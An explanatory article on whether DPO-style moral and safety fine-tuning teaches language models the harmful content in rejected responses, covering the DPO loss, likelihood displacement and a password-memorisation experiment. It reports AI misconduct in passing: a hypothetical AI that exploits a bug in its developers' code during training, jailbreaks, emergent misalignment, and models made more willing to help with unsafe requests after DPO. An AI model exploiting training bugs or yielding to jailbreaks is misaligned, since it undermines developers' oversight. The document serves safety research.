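# Does training AI models to prefer virtue over evil also teach them harmful content?

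## What evil-versus-virtue training is and what it might teach

Contrastive moral fine-tuning is a way of giving a language model moral values. Developers show the model a prompt with two responses, one virtuous and one immoral, and adjust it to favour the virtuous one. Many chatbots are trained in a similar way, except that the preferred response is the safer or more helpful one. Half of the responses in moral fine-tuning are text that nobody wants the model to write, and the model might learn harmful content from them. How worrying this is depends a lot on what the immoral responses contain and what counts as learning from them.

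### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Training changes these strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as learning from examples instead of from hand-written instructions. When the model makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the weights, and over many rounds the network comes to represent patterns in the data. In the report's example, a model trained on enough English Romantic poetry can recognise a new poem in that style and write one. The same procedure would teach a model to recognise and write blackmail letters if the training data contained enough of them.

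Most of this learning happens in pretraining, when the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, so the proportions are public for these models. Their pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, much of it crawled from the web. Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue any text it receives but does not yet behave like an assistant.

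Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset to change its behaviour. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given responses. Preference training, which uses good and bad responses together, follows. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all training after the base model at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than 1 percent of the pretraining figure. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million examples for SFT and then 150,000 preference pairs.

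Rejected responses are therefore a small fraction of a model's training text, and they come after it has been trained on much of the web, including material about cruelty and crime. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven base models and found that each one's internal activity already separated all five of the moral categories tested. Later training rearranged these distinctions rather than creating them. Still, a small amount of text can have a large effect if it comes last and consistently favors one kind of behavior, so the small proportion of rejected responses doesn't by itself show that their effect is small.

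### A preference pair: Todd's phone call

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). Annotators typically read two responses from a model and indicate which they prefer, the standard method described in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). Pairs for moral training can also come ready-made. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) contains 12,000 short narratives collected from paid online workers. Each has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, an intention, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence.

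Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025) print one of the stories beside their French translation in *HISTOIRESMORALES*. Its norm is that leaving a parent's phone calls unanswered is hurtful. Todd is with friends and wants to go to a bar when his parents call. In the moral version, he answers, tells them he will call back later and then goes to the bar, and his parents are reassured. In the immoral version, he ignores the call and goes to the bar, and his parents worry.

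A developer can turn this into a preference pair by using the norm, the situation and the intention as the prompt, the first action as the chosen response and the second as the rejected one. Training then makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method, trains directly on the pairs, without a separate model to score responses.

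Todd gets to the bar either way because Emelin and colleagues required both actions to be plausible ways of reaching the same goal. They also told the writers to keep morally loaded words such as "steal" out of the actions. As a result, the two responses differ mainly in whether Todd respects the norm, which is what the pair is supposed to teach. The endings are less well balanced, since moral actions in the dataset tend to turn out well and immoral ones badly. The pattern is strong enough that a classifier given each action and its consequence, but not the norm, could tell moral from immoral actions with 98 to 99 percent accuracy. If a developer left the endings in the pairs, the model might mostly learn to prefer happy endings.

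### Why developers show the bad response at all

Training a model to prefer virtue does not have to involve examples of evil. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a project that computed the decisions an agent with a given moral outlook would make in an economic game, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate those decisions without pairing them with evil ones.

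Training a model to imitate good answers makes them more likely, but does little to make plausible bad answers less likely. In Todd's case, the good and bad actions share most of their words (the call, the parents, the bar, the friends), so a model that learns to write the good one also learns much of the bad one.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured the effect of negative examples on multiple-choice school science questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, on correct answers only, and its accuracy rose from 60 to 66 percent. Correct answers became more likely, but the most tempting wrong answers hardly became less likely. They then trained a second copy on wrong answers and scored each option by how much more likely the first copy made it than the second. Accuracy rose to 81 percent. Most of the gain came from increasing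 the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points. Wrong answers that sound right helped most, although even unrelated text helped a little. This evidence suggests that the Todd pair is well built, because its two evenings are nearly identical.

The setup is quite different from moral training, though, because the second copy learned to imitate the wrong answers, and the pair of copies could only choose among options, not write text. Hamdan and Yuret's explanation of the result is also relevant to the question of harm. They argue that a few hundred wrong answers cannot have taught the model much science it lacked, so the base model must already have had the knowledge, and the contrast helped to sort it.

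Results from safety training suggest the same conclusion, but less clearly. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) compared training methods on Alpaca-7B, a small model with basic instruction training, using about 14,000 pairs from a safety dataset. An automatic scorer rated how harmful the model's answers were, with lower scores being better.

| Training | Harmfulness | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
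|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 1.36 | 38.6 |
| Imitating the safe responses | −0.35 | 33.2 |
| DPO on the same pairs | −1.02 | 38.6 |
| Imitating cleaner, machine-written good responses | −1.44 | 27.0 |

On the same data, DPO, which contrasts preferred and dispreferred responses, reduced harm more than imitating the preferred responses did, without reducing general knowledge. But imitating better responses reduced harm more than DPO on the original pairs, although it left the model with a knowledge score close to chance. So part of the problem was the original preferred responses. Duan and colleagues found that a substantial share of the preferred responses in common safety datasets were toxic, and that preferred and dispreferred responses often differed only slightly in harmfulness. A model trained on such pairs may learn harmful content from the responses it is supposed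 to imitate, which is a different problem from learning it from the rejected ones.

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, makes a more philosophical case for the bad half too, arguing that people can say what is wrong with a response far more reliably than they can say which response is best. "Best" depends on who asks, why, and what they already know, and no finite set of comparisons captures all that. Prohibitions, in Cheng's account, are separate and checkable, and each new one rules out more answers without readmitting any. Cheng offers no experiments, and concedes that helpfulness and tone still need positive examples. The argument fits weapon instructions better than it fits Todd. Ignoring a parent's call is unkind on the way to a bar but fine during an exam, so "wrong" here depends on context about as much as "best" does. Perhaps that is why a Moral Stories entry has two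 sentences on the situation and the intention before any action.

### Where the evil half comes from

People write some of the training data by hand, as with Moral Stories. The workers were told to describe realistic, everyday events and avoid offensive language. The typical wrong is social, such as snubbing someone, breaking a promise or letting a dog off its leash, so someone who read all 12,000 immoral actions would learn very few harmful skills.

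HH-RLHF, a widely used safety dataset of about 160,000 pairs, includes discriminatory language and discussions of abuse, violence, self-harm and exploitation, according to *Suan* (2026). To create the harmlessness data, people prompted models to give potentially harmful responses and selected the more harmful ones, which steered the conversation further toward harm (*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, 2026).

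Other developers generate the bad responses with a model that has had little or no safety training. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) trained base models from Meta's Llama family on 52,000 general instruction examples, then collected their answers to prompts written mostly by other models. The resulting 265,000 question-and-answer pairs span 19 categories of harm, from insults to cybercrime and human trafficking. A developer can also instruct a capable model to answer as a villain would. Whether the answers contain dangerous knowledge then depends on the villain, since a competent poisoner has some and a rude waiter doesn't.

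The amount of harmful detail varies widely, even within safety datasets. *DOG-DPO* (2026) includes a sample pair in which the prompt asks for tips on stealing someone's personal information. The chosen response refuses, while the rejected response opens by stressing the importance of protecting personal information, which would be of little use to a thief.

Neither the label "rejected" nor the label "severe" shows whether an answer's instructions work, so an estimate of what a dataset could teach would need to check the instructions themselves. Ji and colleagues grade unsafe answers as minor, moderate or severe by how far the harm would spread and who would have to respond to it. An answer can be severe on that scale because it endorses an atrocity, even if it contains no working procedure. Small models wrote many of these answers, so some of the procedures that do appear may well be wrong.

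### Four things "teaching harmful content" can mean

The phrase covers at least four different outcomes, and people who disagree about the danger of contrastive training are often talking about different ones.

One thing this training might teach is new harmful knowledge, meaning information that helps someone do harm, such as a working procedure, and that the model did not have before. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) gives an example. An AI system in training finds a bug in its developers' code and exploits it. The developers cannot fix the bug, so they train the system against the exploit by giving it the lowest possible reward. The model might memorise the bug in order to avoid it, and later reproduce it somewhere else. Roger uses the term "negative knowledge" for information that a model has learned only from text it was trained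 not to produce. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a safety-trained model to give a forbidden answer, are poor evidence of negative knowledge because, as Roger points out, the model could usually have given that answer before its safety training.

Establishing that a model has gained new knowledge therefore takes two kinds of evidence. Experiments that place a secret only in rejected responses can show whether a model retains such text. Comparisons with base models show whether the text in real datasets contains information the model lacked. Todd's pair fails the second test because any model could already state that people can ignore phones.

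A model could also gain a fuller repertoire of bad conduct, such as plausible excuses and small manipulations suited to a particular setting, without learning a single dangerous fact. This kind of gain is vaguer, but earlier models did have room to get better at writing bad conduct. When Emelin and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write actions for their stories, human judges found that 69 percent of one model's moral actions respected the norm, while only 62 percent of the immoral actions it wrote on request broke it. They suspected that the pretraining text mostly showed people behaving acceptably. Those models date from 2020, and the gap has probably shrunk a great deal since, because current models are much better at fiction. The relevant evidence is a comparison of how well a model writes wrongdoing on request before and after the training, together with information about what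 pretraining already supplied.

A model's disposition is what it tends to do, as distinct from what it knows how to do. Contrastive training pushes disposition in the right direction because it makes the evil response less likely relative to the virtuous one. A model might therefore store a recipe from a rejected response and still become less inclined to give it to anyone. Disposition can also differ when the information is the same. Swapping the labels on Todd's pair adds no information, yet when Leteno and colleagues trained models on Moral Stories pairs in either direction, the models shifted towards whichever action was labelled "chosen". *Geometry of Values* (2026) reports something similar for small Llama models trained on two-option moral dilemmas. The learned preference amounts to a set of weight changes that a developer can add or subtract, and subtracting them flips the model's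 ranking of the values.

The most alarming evidence about disposition comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In the basic experiments, the model is trained to imitate the bad examples. The results show what could happen if labels were wrong or reversed, but they are much weaker evidence about a model trained to avoid producing the same text. Tests of whether a preference for virtue carries over to unfamiliar situations also measure disposition. They provide little evidence about knowledge, since a model can behave well everywhere and still have memorised harmful content.

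The remaining danger is that someone other than the developer could use a file of labelled evil responses to train a bad model. Emelin and colleagues call the immoral choices "a useful negative training signal" and, in the same passage, acknowledge that adversaries could use them to train agents that violate norms on purpose. Ji and colleagues give a similar warning about their safety dataset. Measuring what the original model retained would not resolve this concern, which depends on who can obtain the file, how many examples a hostile developer would need, and whether that developer could have generated equally good ones without it. The likely misuse of Moral Stories is to train an unpleasant chatbot. If a safety dataset's rejected responses contain working instructions, a person could also read them directly, without training a model.

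## What the training does with the rejected response

DPO adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how poorly the model separates the two responses in a pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a replacement for an older procedure that needed more computation. An evil response affects the model only through the loss, so the one-line formula for the loss determines most of what training does with that text, including some effects developers did not intend.

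### The loss, symbol by symbol

For one pair, the DPO loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one (for "winning" and "losing").
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes the response $y$ after the prompt $x$. The $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, the frozen copy from before preference training.
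- $\log$ is the natural logarithm.
- $\Delta_w$ is the change in the chosen response's log-probability, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, and $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected response.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer picks, commonly 0.1. It sets how much a change in probability counts.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

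Each Δ measures how much more likely a response has become since preference training began, and is negative if the response has become less likely. The difference between the two Δs, times β, is the margin, and the loss shrinks as the margin grows. The developer averages the loss over all the pairs in the dataset.

The formula depends only on the difference between the change in the preferred response's likelihood and the change in the rejected response's. It sets no target for how likely either response should be when training ends, and much of the later research on DPO deals with the consequences.

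### Why training needs the evil text word for word

To reduce the loss, the training software computes its gradient, which shows for every weight how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. Write $m$ for the margin. The slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model never changes, so its probabilities drop out, and the gradient of $m$ is β times the gradient of the chosen log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected one. Multiplying the two results gives

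$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

Training moves the weights against this gradient, so the first term in the brackets makes the chosen text more likely and the second makes the rejected text less likely. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the whole update. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already separates well have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor. Training the model only to imitate the chosen response would use the first term alone. If an annotator had swapped the labels, the same formula would make the evil text more likely.

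DPO does not work from a description of the fault, such as "rudeness to parents". It lowers the probability of one particular text, and a language model assigns that probability token by token:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})$$

Here $y_{l,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of the rejected response and $y_{l,<t}$ is everything before it. To make "Todd ignores the call" less likely, the software runs the model over exactly those words, records the probability of each actual next token, and works backwards to find how each weight contributed to those probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives the result at each position as the model's predicted probabilities for all possible tokens, minus a vector with a 1 at the actual next token and 0 everywhere else. Replacing "ignores" with "declines" would therefore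 produce a different update.

The rejected text also changes the model's weights, but its contribution has the opposite sign from that of the chosen text. Researchers have used memorised passwords to test whether anyone could recover the rejected text from those changes.

### Todd's pair in numbers

Suppose a model gives Todd's virtuous action, the chosen response, a log-probability of −40 and the immoral one, the rejected response, −50. A log-probability of −40 is a probability of about four in a billion billion, which is ordinary for one exact wording among so many possible ones. Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose training then lowers the chosen response to −42 and the rejected one to −90, with β at 0.1.

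| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-probability | −40 | −42 |
| Rejected log-probability | −50 | −90 |
| Margin | 0 | 3.8 |
| Weight on the update | 0.5 | 0.022 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.022 |

The log-probability of the chosen response fell by 2 and that of the rejected one by 40, so the margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 40) = 3.8. The loss has fallen by 97 percent even though the virtuous action has become about seven times less likely, so someone watching only the loss could mistake this for success.

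Raising the chosen response's log-probability by 38 and leaving the rejected one unchanged would have produced the same loss. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so the chosen log-probability can rise from −40 to 0 at most, which would give a margin of 4.0 and a loss of 0.018. The rejected log-probability has no lower limit, so lowering it can keep reducing the loss.

In real training runs, both the chosen and rejected responses can become less likely. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on pairs from HH-RLHF. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 units on average, and that of the rejected ones fell by 26.35. This was progress by the measure that DPO optimises, because the gap between them widened by 14.45.

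### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so when some responses lose probability, others gain it. Todd's two exact wordings never had enough probability to matter. But the model uses the same weights for every response, so an update that makes one sentence less likely also affects thousands of similar ones, whose combined probability can be large.

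By 2024 several groups had noticed that DPO often made chosen responses less likely. Ren and Sutherland tracked a range of responses resembling the chosen or the rejected one and found that none became more likely during DPO. They attributed the lost probability to what they call the squeezing effect, which comes from the last step of a model's calculation, when it converts its scores for every possible next token into probabilities that sum to 1. In the simplest case, a training step against one token lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability.

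Suppose four words could come next, with probabilities of 70, 20, 9 and 1 percent, and the rejected response uses the least likely one. One large training step against that word changes the probabilities to about 80, 14, 6 and 0.2 percent. The rejected word loses less than one percentage point, while the most likely word gains ten, almost all of it from the two middle words. DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which offsets some of this. But after the first word where the responses differ, the model is predicting from different preceding text in each, so the two pushes no longer act on the same prediction.

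The effect is worst when the rejected text was unlikely to begin with. This is likely in moral training, because a person or another model often writes the evil response, which a polite chatbot would rarely have produced. In Mouiche and Bahi's run, the model's most likely output gained 5.85 units of log-probability while unrelated responses lost 27.55. The usual symptom is dull, repetitive writing. The effect becomes a safety problem only if the responses that gain probability are harmful.

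Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that DPO can make the chosen response less likely and a response with the opposite meaning more likely. They called the fall in chosen responses "likelihood displacement". They first trained models on a single prompt, which presented a statement and asked for a one-word answer on whether the model agreed. The chosen answer was "No" and the rejected one was "Never". In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

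Their explanation is geometric. A model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. A DPO step moves the model's internal state along the chosen vector minus the rejected one. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the two vectors have much in common, so the subtraction removes much of what makes "No" mean no. The remainder can point towards unrelated words, or towards "Yes".

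The researchers then ran the same kind of training on a realistic task, teaching two safety-trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. They trained the models on 85 percent of the resulting pairs.

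| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and refusals fell by similar amounts on the held-out test prompts. The models were more likely to help with unsafe requests after training that was intended only to make them refuse.

The models were already fairly safe, so in more than 70 percent of the pairs both responses were refusals, and DPO was teaching them to prefer one refusal over another. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, refusal rates dropped in both cases, as they had with the full dataset. So exposure to evil text was not the cause of the drop. DPO can make a model more harmful even when its training pairs contain no harmful responses, and the harmful answers it then gives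 must come from what it could already write.

The researchers developed a similarity score to find the pairs responsible for displacement. They summed the model's internal states over each response, took the inner product of the two sums (which is large when they point the same way), and subtracted the squared length of the chosen response's sum. On UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, they trained on batches of 512 pairs with different scores, and the ranking by score exactly matched the ranking by displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

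Training on only the 5 percent of pairs whose responses differed most, according to a length-adjusted version of this score, raised refusal rates above where they had started. Adding an imitation term for the chosen response also prevented the drop, but improved refusals less. Training on a third dataset, with more varied responses that human raters had labelled, caused no displacement.

This is mostly good news for contrastive moral fine-tuning, because a saint's answer and a villain's are about as distinct as a pair can be. Todd's pair is harder to classify because its actions share most of their words. Hamdan and Yuret found such close contrasts the most useful in their science questions, but close contrasts may also carry the greater risk of displacement. That risk depends on whether the model represents answering the phone and ignoring it as similar acts, which shared wording alone doesn't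 determine. The most worrying pairs are those a developer collects late in training, when the model behaves well and even its "bad" answer is good, only slightly worse than the preferred one.

### Why the rejected response can dominate

DPO pushes the log-probabilities of the two responses equally hard in opposite directions. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that the push on the probabilities themselves is strongly unbalanced. A logarithm is steepest near zero, so the slope of the loss with respect to a response's probability $\pi$ is proportional to $1/\pi$. The less likely the rejected response becomes, the more each further small cut to its probability lowers the loss.

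In their illustration, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. A tiny cut to the rejected response's probability lowers the loss four times as much as an equal increase in the chosen one's. If the rejected response's probability falls to 0.01 while the chosen one's stays at 0.4, the ratio is 40. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks the gradient as the rejected response becomes less likely, but only slowly. With β at 0.1, this tenfold fall reduces the weight from 0.50 to 0.44.

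Driving the rejected response's probability to zero is therefore enough to minimise the loss, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen response's probability. Cho and colleagues checked this in a deliberately extreme setting, training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1 percent of UltraFeedback. Both responses became less likely, the rejected one faster, so responses outside the training data became more likely.

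An obvious repair is to add ordinary imitation of the chosen response to the loss. It works, but Cho and colleagues point out that at common settings the imitation part pushes the chosen response at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and the model can drift far from its reference. They proposed a variant called Bounded-DPO. In the rejected term, it replaces the trained model's probability with a blend of the trained model's and the reference model's:

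$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With λ at 0.5, the blend can never fall below half of the reference model's probability, however unlikely the evil text becomes. In Todd's numbers, the collapse of the rejected response contributed 4.0 to the DPO margin, but it contributes at most 0.07 under Bounded-DPO. The chosen response's fall of 2 now outweighs that, so the margin is −0.13. The loss is 0.76, which is higher than at the start, whereas DPO treated the same result as near-perfect.

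Bounded-DPO also beat DPO on an instruction-following test, scoring 27.2 to 25.3 with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 74.3 to 72.7 with a 7-billion-parameter one. These gains are small, come from single training runs, and are weak evidence about morals or safety. The paper's analysis of the loss is stronger than these results.

### What safety researchers changed in 2026

By 2026 the decline in the probability of chosen responses was a standard finding. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers for DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and works out which changes to the loss would prevent it. The pattern also appears in models that handle images. In *ACPO* (2026), the probability of the chosen response rose at first and then lost most of that gain as DPO continued, while that of the rejected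 response kept falling.

*Suan* studied this effect in safety training, using eight base models trained on general instructions and then on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. In the run that the project tracked, the likelihood of the chosen responses dropped sharply. DPO made the models much safer, but they also refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the models refused too little. The data probably explain the difference, because PKU-SafeRLHF contains many pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer, whereas Razin and colleagues' models were mostly choosing between two refusals.

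*Suan* proposes a loss with two parts. The first gives weight to a pair only if the model does not yet clearly favour the chosen response. Todd's virtuous action starts out 10 units of log-probability ahead, so its weight would be below 0.00002, compared with 0.5 at the start of DPO. The second part pulls both responses back towards their probabilities in the reference model, with a cap on the strength of the pull. If training pushes an evil response far below its original likelihood, this part raises it, but only back towards that level. In the project's tests, the method came close to DPO on safety without the extra refusals.

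Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the push against a rejected response once it has become unlikely. They multiply its term in the loss by a factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the response becomes less likely and equals one half when its typical token probability is 10 percent. In their small-model test, chosen responses gained 1.17 units, compared with a loss of 11.90 under DPO, and unrelated responses lost 1.42 instead of 27.55. The gap between chosen and rejected responses still widened by 8.48, so most of DPO's push against rejected text was apparently unnecessary in that setting.

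In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) address a different problem, which is that models can behave safely on prompts like those in training but fail on others. They measured how strongly a model connects each response to its prompt by how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty. In many safety pairs, the two responses differed widely on this measure. They then split 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs into a balanced half and an unbalanced half. The unbalanced half produced larger margins during training, but models trained on the balanced half scored somewhat better on safety. So a large margin can come from fitting particular texts instead of learning the preference they illustrate.

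The Balanced DPO method weakens the training on whichever response the model connects more strongly to the prompt and strengthens it on the other. The table shows the share of safe answers on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Before | DPO | Balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 80.5% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.1% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67.5% | 78.9% | 85.6% |

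The models usually linked harmful requests more strongly to the safe answer, so Balanced DPO tends to push harder against the unsafe one. Bounded-DPO and Mouiche and Bahi's method instead weaken the push against the rejected answer. Both approaches reportedly improve on DPO, so it seems unlikely that DPO simply gives rejected text too much or too little weight. Zhao and colleagues tested whether models trained with Balanced DPO gave safe answers, while the other two studies mainly measured probabilities and general usefulness.

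*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence for the problem is stronger than the evidence for any one fix, because groups working with different models keep finding that chosen responses become less likely during training. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* added an imitation term that largely prevented this decline, but the margin between chosen and rejected responses still came mostly from making the rejected ones less likely.

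### The same pairs in a reward model

The older procedure that DPO replaced is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It also begins with pairs, but uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score $r$. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out side by side, the reward model's loss has the same shape as DPO's:

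$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log\sigma\left(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\right)$$

Then the language model writes its own responses to a set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model.

In RLHF, the evil text in the dataset changes the weights of the reward model, which often starts as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score for a piece of text. The model that people will talk to is trained only on scores for text it wrote itself. If it never writes that Todd ignores the call, no update to it involves those words. The same would be true of a poison recipe in a rejected response.

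This separation has a drawback, because reinforcement learning can only penalise what the model writes. A vice that appears once in a million responses may never come up in training, whereas a developer using DPO can put it directly into a pair. The model also still trains against bad text when it produces some, as in Roger's example of an AI system that finds and exploits a bug, where the forbidden information came from the system's own behaviour. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that modern reinforcement learning methods also include updates that make some text less likely. The squeezing effect should be milder there, since a model's own responses are seldom as unlikely under the model as text from another source.

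Mathematically, DPO is a shortcut through the same procedure. Rafailov and colleagues began with a known result: for any reward, the language model that best balances a high score against staying close to the reference has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

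$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is infeasible. But $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives exactly the DPO loss. A single model now both scores responses and generates them, so training on the evil text changes the weights of the model that will answer users. The tuned model and its reference together therefore contain some information about what the developers rejected.

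The two procedures have the same ideal solution, but it assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so in practice they can produce different models. The source of the pairs also matters. In the recipe that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference model writes both responses and people choose between them, so the rejected text is something the model could already have written. Developers often instead use ready-made datasets, whose rejected responses can contain facts or procedures that the model has never encountered.

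## Whether a model retains what it is trained to reject

When a rejected response contains something new to the model, DPO can make that response less likely in two ways. The model may learn to avoid a general feature of the text, such as cruelty or swearing, which makes all text with that feature less likely. Or it may memorise the text in order to avoid it. Memorising would give the model negative knowledge, which someone might later extract.

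### The password experiment

The cleanest test uses rejected text with no general features for a model to learn. Roger used passwords of 16 tokens drawn at random from an alphabet of 26. No rule separates permitted passwords from forbidden ones, so a model can avoid the forbidden ones only by memorizing them. Roger trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on three kinds of password.

| Kind of password | Number | Training after the word "regular" | Training after the word "reverse" |
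|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8,192 in the first phase | Write them | None |
| Useful negative | 2,432 | Avoid them | Write them |
| Held-out negative | 128 | Avoid them | None |

Random passwords never repeated, while each negative password appeared 60 times.

In the first phase, the model was trained to imitate random passwords until it reproduced the format and gave each correct token a probability of about 1 in 26, the best possible for random text. The second phase used only DPO, with a random password as the chosen response and a negative one as the rejected response in every pair. This pushed the negative passwords down to extremely low probabilities. In the third phase, the model learned to write the useful negatives after the word "reverse", while the earlier training on "regular" continued.

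The model might have learned from this reversal to recite only the passwords it had practised, or it might have learned a broader rule, to write under "reverse" whatever is forbidden under "regular". The held-out negatives show which it learned, because the broader rule would make the held-out passwords more likely too, although the model had never practised writing them.

They became 13 percent more likely on average over eight runs (p < 0.0003). Random passwords, measured the same way, stayed slightly below chance.

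The 13 percent increase applies to each token, so the correct one had a probability of about 4.3 percent instead of 3.8. Over 16 tokens this compounds to a factor of about seven, but the chance of guessing a whole password started at one in 44 billion trillion, so nobody could obtain one by asking the model for it. Roger also took the figure from the moment in the third phase when the held-out passwords were most likely, and the network did not stay in that state.

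A more direct way to find the passwords is to look for tokens with abnormally low probabilities, which the forbidden tokens have after the DPO phase. Roger notes that a user who can see the model's probabilities could do this. So the passwords were in the weights and fairly accessible to someone with that access, even though the model hardly used them in a new context.

### Why ordinary moral training is a milder case

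The effect depended on several conditions. Roger had to freeze the second half of the network during the DPO phase, which forced the model to store the passwords in its earlier layers. If the model stores a password in the last step, where it turns internal states into token probabilities, the stored information can suppress the password but can't be retrieved with any other prompt. The two prefixes were also necessary, and the held-out passwords had to be less than a quarter of all the negatives. Only some of the Pythia models showed the effect.

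Roger's companion post, *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, calls the set-up a "worst-case toy setting". It also predicts that freezing will matter less in much larger networks, which the experiment doesn't test. If that is right, the conditions may be easier to meet in a commercial model than in this one.

In moral training, a model can learn to avoid the general features of evil responses, but the forbidden passwords in the password task had no such features. This difference probably matters more than the frozen layers. As the model learns to avoid those features, the margin between the two responses grows and the pair's weight in the DPO update shrinks, leaving little pressure to memorise the exact wording. Each forbidden password also appeared 60 times, whereas developers typically go through a preference dataset only a few times.

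The third phase is the least realistic, because it taught the model to recite 95 percent of the text it had learned to avoid. Something similar could happen by accident if a company trained a chatbot against a file of evil responses and later fine-tuned it to write convincing villains for a game, using some of the same responses as examples. The request for a villain would then work like the word "reverse", and evil responses missing from the new data might become slightly more likely too. A hostile developer could do this deliberately with a published dataset, but someone who already has 95 percent of the file would gain little from recovering the rest.

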